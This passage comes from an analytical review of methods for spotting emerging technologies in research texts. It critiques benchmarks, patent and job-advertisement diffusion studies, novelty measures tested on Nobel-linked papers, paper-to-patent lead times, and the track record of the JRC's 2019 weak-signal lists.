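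The systems never declined to answer on the seven topics with no signals, which Zhou and colleagues count as a weakness. But the prompt asked for at least ten signals unless the system could not name that many, so this is weak evidence about whether the systems could recognise that a topic had none.

More seriously, the reference signals are themselves defined by frequency. The two researchers who reviewed the 125 candidates rejected 59, all but one because of the shape of the frequency curve. The rejected candidates include code generation models and reasoning in large language models, so a system would have got no credit for naming them, although both have plainly mattered since.

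Changing the method in 2024 may also exaggerate some signals' growth. In earlier years, a paper counts only if its own abstract matches the candidate, but in 2024 any paper on the topic counts if it cites one of the early papers, even in passing. One direction in multimodal AI had a single paper in 2023 and 18 citing papers in 2024, which gave it a tenfold rise. The growth test excluded it because one paper cannot form a trend, but the same effect could raise the 2024 figures of candidates that passed.

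The benchmark covers only AI, and Zhou and colleagues did not test term counts or topic models because those produce trends for a whole corpus instead of answers about a given topic. Testing them on the benchmark's 66 signals would also be partly circular, since the team selected signals that were rare and growing steadily, and a method that looks for such terms would find many of them. A more informative measure would be the method's precision, meaning the share of terms that looked promising at the end of 2023 that went on to rise in 2024.

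In five of the seven topics without signals, no candidate passed the four tests, and 86–92% of the candidates had appeared in only one year by the end of 2023. Between 0.5% and 6% of those rose in 2024, and nothing in their earlier counts distinguished them from the rest.

Steady growth did not guarantee later citations either. In research on self-supervised image networks, which learn from unlabelled pictures, contrastive pretraining went from one paper in 2019 to 65 in 2023, or 11% of that year's papers. Almost any growth measure would have flagged it, but in 2024 only seven of 664 papers cited the early work. Researchers were still using the technique, but they had moved it to transformers, so the later papers were outside the corpus.

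## Tests against patents, jobs, prizes and expert judgement

Governments scan for new technologies because these may affect jobs, industries and public health, so flagged terms also need to be checked against evidence from outside the research literature. Researchers have used job advertisements, companies' calls with investors, patents, scientific prizes and expert opinion. Most of these studies start from technologies that had already succeeded, so they are more useful for tracing successes than for judging forecasts.

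### From patents to job advertisements

In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2024; *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues followed more than a thousand technologies from American patents into job advertisements. They used patents instead of papers because they wanted specific products and techniques, not general scientific principles.

They began with the full text of about three million patents that American inventors had applied for between 1976 and 2014. From these they took two-word phrases and narrowed them down in stages:

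| Condition | Phrases left |
|---|---|
| Appears at least twice in one patent | 17 million |
| Absent from general American English before 1970 | 1.5 million |
| Appears in patents with at least 1,000 normalised citations in total | 36,563 |
| Matches a Wikipedia page about a technology | 4,277 |
| Patenting accelerated after 1976 | 1,899 |

The second condition compares the phrases with pre-1970 texts from the Corpus of Historical American English. Because the texts are that old, the comparison can't remove a phrase for becoming famous later, whereas a comparison with recent books can. The condition removes "equipment used" but keeps "cloud computing", because the phrase wasn't in everyday use in 1970, even though "cloud" was.

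For the third condition, the team divided each patent's citations by the average for patents in the same class and year. A phrase therefore needed as many citations as 1,000 average patents would receive.

The Wikipedia condition separates technologies from other new subjects. A page passes if it has section titles such as "applications" or "types" and none such as "symptoms" or "business model". This keeps "fingerprint sensor" and drops "Parkinson's disease" and "performance metrics". Research assistants checked 700 pages by hand, and the filter's results matched 73% of the judgements they were confident in.

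Finally, each phrase needs an emergence year, which is the first year in which it reaches 100 patents, weighted by citations, and that count then grows by at least 10% a year for five years. The team smoothed the counts with a five-year average centred on each year, so the last growth figure needs two more years of data, and an emergence year could not have been identified until seven years afterwards.

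The 1,899 phrases belong to 1,286 technologies, because several phrases can share a Wikipedia page. Kalyani and colleagues searched for the phrases in about 200 million online job advertisements, mostly from 2010 to 2019, and found 51 million that mentioned at least one. They ignored the first and last 50 words of each advertisement, where employers tend to describe the company. With those words excluded, 91% of the mentions in a hand-checked sample of 1,000 concerned a task the employee would perform, such as entering data on a touch screen.

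To see which technologies mattered to business, the team also counted mentions in 321,373 earnings calls, in which the managers of listed companies discuss results with investors. The 276 technologies that came up in the most calls account for 77% of the job advertisements that mention any of the technologies. The averages per technology are:

| Earnings calls | Example | Job advertisements | Patents |
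|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | smartphone | 141,634 | 7,682 |
| 10 to 99 | pulse oximeter | 26,128 | 4,287 |
| Fewer than 10 | ultrasonic horn | 1,165 | 3,005 |

The top group has about 120 times as many job advertisements as the bottom group but only 2.6 times as many patents. This is strong evidence that the number of documents about a technology is a poor indicator of its economic importance, at least among technologies that already have thousands of patents.

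Job advertisements have their own bias, though, towards tools that many people use at work. NMOS transistors, an older type of computer-chip component, are in the bottom group, although smartphones could not exist without transistors. Employers also stop mentioning a technology once everyone takes it for granted, and advertisements don't show the jobs that a technology destroyed.

A more basic limit is that the study selected phrases partly by their impact. A phrase could enter only if its patents were highly cited, it had a Wikipedia page and its use grew for five years. About one in 800 of the 1.5 million new phrases met all these conditions, and the team did not search for the others in the job advertisements. The study therefore shows how successful technologies spread, but not whether anyone could have recognised them early. An analyst could test this by using only patent data up to,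 say, 1995 to flag phrases by their growth, then looking up every new phrase, including those that had not grown, in the advertisements of the 2010s.

### How long technologies take to spread

Kalyani and colleagues also measured how technology jobs spread across 917 American urban areas. For each area and technology, they calculated

normalised share = area's share of the technology's job advertisements / area's share of all job advertisements

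An area with 2% of all advertisements and 6% of those that mention machine learning has a normalised share of 3. The team then divided the standard deviation of these shares across areas by their mean. The result is zero if a technology's jobs are spread the same way as jobs in general.

For the technologies in the top group, this measure starts at 5.58 in the emergence year and falls by 0.068 a year, so it would reach zero after 82 years. An estimate based on changes within each technology in the whole sample gives 54 years.

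Both figures come from extending a straight line far beyond the data. The main analysis covers ten years of advertisements and treats every technology older than 30 years as if it were 30. If the measure instead fell by a constant 1.85% a year, the initial rate in the second estimate, it would halve in about 37 years and never reach zero. The figures also describe an even geographic spread of jobs, and a technology can change daily life long before that happens, as smartphones did.

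Early jobs also differ from later ones. In the emergence year, 57% of a technology's jobs require a college degree, and that share falls by 0.23 percentage points a year. Jobs cluster where inventors filed the early patents, and this advantage lasts about 45 years for highly skilled jobs and 31 years for less skilled ones. Someone who judged a flagged technology by its first few years of hiring would see mostly graduate jobs in a few cities.

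### New phrases in prize-winning papers

Prizes offer another test, because a committee has judged that the work mattered. Arts and colleagues, who measure novelty by the new words and phrases in a paper's title and abstract, tested their method on 584 papers from 1902 to 2007 that had led to Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry or medicine. They matched each one with a paper from the same journal, year and subfield that had no link to a Nobel Prize.

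One of their measures counts the new noun phrases in a paper. Another also counts how often later papers reuse them:

reuse = ∑ (1 + *u*ᵢ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the number of later papers that use new phrase *i*. A paper that introduces three phrases, used by 0, 4 and 95 later papers, scores 1 + 5 + 96 = 102. The paper that introduced "polymerase chain reaction", the standard method of copying DNA, scores far higher because 116,146 later papers use the phrase.

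The team then used each measure to predict which papers had led to prizes, with adjustments for factors such as text length, year and subfield:

| Measure | Available | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New phrases | at publication | 70% | 66% | 0.76 |
| New phrases and their reuse | years later | 74% | 67% | 0.79 |

Two older measures of novelty, based on unusual combinations of cited journals, could not distinguish the prize-winning papers from the others. New phrases are therefore a better signal on the day a paper appears. Knowing how often later papers reused the phrases added little.

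The precision would be much lower in a real scan because half of the papers in this test had led to prizes. With a precision of 70% and a recall of 66%, the method must have wrongly flagged 28% of the comparison papers. If one paper in 1,000 were of Nobel quality, the same recall and false-flag rate would give a precision of 0.2%. However, the comparison papers came from the same journals as the winners, so the method might flag a smaller share of ordinary papers. Some of the false flags may also be important work that won no prize. One comparison paper introduced the phrase "midinfrared quantum cascade laser".

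To check whether the new terms were the important ones, the team also looked for them in the Nobel website's description of each prize. About 61% of the new phrases in the Nobel papers, and 69% of the new words, appear there. But for a quarter of the 234 prizes, none of the linked papers introduced a new phrase. For 57%, none introduced a new word, so a search for new single words alone would have missed those discoveries.

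Nobel committees reward science more often than technology, so patents are a useful second test. *Natural language processing to identify the creation and impact of new technologies* (Arts, Hou and Gomez, 2021) collected 393 patents linked to honours such as the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the National Inventors Hall of Fame, and used the 259 filed since 1980. For comparison, it also used patents that the American office had granted but the European and Japanese offices had both rejected, which should contain little that is new.

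New pairs of keywords, and the later reuse of those pairs, were the best measures for identifying both groups. This result is encouraging for scoring whole patents but less useful for naming technologies. Inventors introduced about 670 million new pairs after 1980, and half of all patents contain at least 16 of them, so an analyst could not read through them all to find the few that name something important.

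### Lead times from papers to patents and products

If abstracts give early warning, terms should appear in them before they appear in patents or products. Sternfeld and colleagues found that language-model terms appeared in preprints in late 2022 and in US patent applications in mid-2024, but the patent office's confidentiality period may explain most of that gap.

We also can't use the gap to estimate the lead time from preprint to product. The preprint surge began around the release of ChatGPT, the most famous product, in November 2022 and was largely a response to it, so a scanner who waited for the surge would have had no warning of ChatGPT.

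A single surge is also weak evidence about other technologies. In a preliminary draft, *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, Arts and Melluso compared 27 million noun phrases from scientific papers with the full text of 7.7 million US patents. Of the 7.9 million phrases found in both, 57% appeared first in a paper and 43% in a patent.

One of the phrases that first appeared in a patent is "interleukin-7", the name of a protein that immune cells need in order to develop. The company Immunex filed the patent in 1988, and 997 papers have used the phrase since. DNA microarrays also appeared in a patent before they appeared in papers.

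These percentages use each patent's filing date, when the public could not yet read the patent. Of the phrases that began in patents, 621,807 appeared in a paper before the patent office granted the patent. The draft gives this share as 23.8%, but by its own counts it is 18%. If patents had become public only when granted, readers would have seen 65% of the shared phrases first in a paper. Since late 2000 the office has published most applications after 18 months, so the true figure lies between 57% and 65%.

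The team searched the full text of patents but only the titles and abstracts of papers, so a phrase may have appeared in the body of a paper years before its first patent. On the other hand, the patent data start in 1976, while the paper data start in 1901, so the comparison misses phrases introduced in earlier patents. Despite these gaps, it is fair to conclude that someone who scans only abstracts will find many technologies after industry has started work on them.

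Arts and Melluso also report that the scientific phrases in a patent are on average 46 years old, while the papers it cites are on average 10 years old. Neither figure is a lead time. For example, a 2020 patent that mentions polypropylene contributes an age of many decades to the first average, although industry adopted the material long ago. A better measure of lead time would be the median gap between a phrase's first appearance in a paper and its first appearance in a patent, with a separate count of phrases that never reach a patent, which were 71% of the phrases from papers in this sample.

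The draft also reports that about 78% of patents cite no scientific paper, but 95% of those patents contain at least one phrase that first appeared in a paper. Even when an inventor had co-written the paper that introduced a phrase, only 36% of the patents that reused the phrase cited the paper. Checking flagged papers against later patents by citation alone would miss most of these uses, so a backtest should search the text of the patents as well.

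Patents with more scientific phrases also tend to be worth more to investors. Arts and Melluso estimated each patent's value from the rise in the company's share price when the office granted it. Within the same company, patents with one standard deviation more scientific phrases had a 10.9% higher estimated value. This suggests that scientific vocabulary as a whole is commercially relevant, but it does not help a scanner choose between two terms.

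### Software compared with experts

Another test of text mining is whether it finds what experts find. The JRC ran this test with its own software, Tools for Innovation Monitoring (TIM). *A bibliometric-based technique to identify emerging photovoltaic technologies in a comparative assessment* (Moro, Boelman and colleagues, 2018) used TIM to extract keywords by frequency from scientific publications on solar cells, and compared them with the technologies identified in an expert review.

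A 2020 follow-up added wind power, ocean energy and hydropower. It found that reading the top 300 keywords was the best compromise between finding more technologies and saving analysts' time. They included roughly 65% of the technologies the experts had named, though the share varied widely with the sector and the algorithm. VOSviewer gave similar results to TIM, but this is weak confirmation because both programs extract frequent terms from the same kind of text.

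The 65% is recall, the share of technologies on the experts' list that the software also found. If the experts had named 20 technologies, the software would have found 13. If each of those matched one keyword, an analyst would still have 287 other keywords to read. Some of these might be technologies that the experts had overlooked, and many would be ordinary vocabulary. Counting only matches doesn't distinguish between the two, so it can't show what the software adds to an expert panel.

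It would be more informative to merge both lists, hide where each item came from, and have a second group of experts judge them all. Each method could then get credit for finding what the other had missed. The judges would still only be predicting what will matter, and experts can share blind spots. Checking the merged list again ten years later would be a stronger test.

Some studies ask an expert only to approve the software's output. *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* took terms from 4,992 AI papers published between 2010 and 2019. An expert approved the 14 highest-scoring terms and preferred them to the terms from Porter and Carley's older emergence score.

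The approved list starts well, with convolutional neural networks and deep reinforcement learning, but it also includes "clinical practice", "health care" and "big data". The older score ranked "machine learning" and "deep learning" first, which fits its bias toward large topics. The expert may well have been right about which list was better, but approval of a list that includes "health care" is not strong evidence that the method finds emerging technologies.

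The new score also includes the number of recent patents that mention each term. This is a sensible way to add information about practical use, but the same patents cannot then serve as an independent test, because the top-ranked terms will have many patents whether or not the method can predict anything.

### The record of the Joint Research Centre's lists

The JRC drew up its lists of weak signals by sorting terms by how recent their papers were and then checking the terms by hand. These lists are a rare chance to judge real scans. The 2019 list used publications up to 2018, so its 256 entries have had more than seven years to develop.

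Picking out famous entries would make the list look better than it is. A fairer sample is the five signals that Eulaerts and colleagues themselves chose in the 2019 report to illustrate their indicators, since they made the choice before anyone knew the outcomes:

| Signal | Interpretation in 2019 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Internet of Vehicles | More than half of the documents are patents, so it could be close to commercial use | Many new cars have a data connection, but few exchange messages with each other |
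| 5G security | Recent, but not a subject of fierce scientific debate | EU countries agreed on joint security measures in January 2020, and several restricted equipment from Huawei |
| MK-8591, an HIV drug | Very recent, with few patents | American regulators halted trials in 2021 over safety. Merck resumed with lower doses and applied for approval of a combined pill in 2025 |
| Underwater wireless power transfer | Intense research, but unclear industrial potential | Still a niche, mainly for recharging underwater drones |
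| Zika vaccine | Moderate interest from industry | No vaccine had reached the market by 2025. The epidemic had faded, which made large trials difficult |

Only 5G security has clearly mattered to policymakers so far, and it was hardly a weak signal. In March 2019, two months before the JRC began its scan, the European Commission had already asked member states to assess the risks of 5G networks. The drug may still become important. The report was suitably cautious in interpreting underwater charging and the Zika vaccine.

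Five signals are far too few to estimate a success rate. Even if the JRC had drawn them at random, one success in five would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 70%. It instead chose them to show different kinds of signal, so they may not be typical of the list.

The scan's full list omits mRNA vaccines and language models, arguably the two most important new technologies of the next five years. It has ten entries on neural networks, including the long short-term memory network, an older design that transformers soon replaced in most language tasks. It doesn't include the transformer, which already existed. These omissions were picked with hindsight, so they can't be used to estimate the scan's recall, but a policymaker who relied on the list would have had no warning of mRNA vaccines or language models.

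The list also includes successes such as semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that later became one of the world's best-selling medicines. But American regulators had already approved it for diabetes in December 2017, so the scan was early only for its use against obesity.

Anyone scoring the list would also have to decide how to treat entries that are not technologies, such as a virus that infects grapevines, "energy justice", "cargo bikes" and "drug cryptomarkets". Some of these may matter a great deal to policy, but it isn't clear what would count as success for a virus.

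The JRC's later lists cover 2020, 2021 and 2024. The 2024 list is too recent to be much of a test of foresight, and some of its entries, such as large language models, were already famous by then because of ChatGPT. It also includes masked face recognition, which became a popular research subject during the Covid pandemic. Because the list favours subjects with recent papers, masked face recognition would score highly even if interest in it was about to fade.

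Nobody seems to have scored the lists systematically. In 2019 Eulaerts and colleagues planned to have experts assess the signals' significance and future impact through repeated surveys and workshops. The introduction to the 2024 report describes the group's later use of weak signals in work on border control and nuclear safety, and cites the comparisons with experts on renewable energy, but it cites no study of what became of the earlier signals.

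Such a study would take fairly little work. The 2019 scan started from a dictionary of more than four million terms, so for each of the 256 signals an analyst could pick a comparison term from the same field with a similar number of papers in 2018. Judges who did not know which terms the JRC had chosen would then look for products, technical standards, regulations and medical approvals up to 2026. If the JRC's signals did no better than the comparison terms, the scan would have added nothing beyond a list of subjects with few papers.
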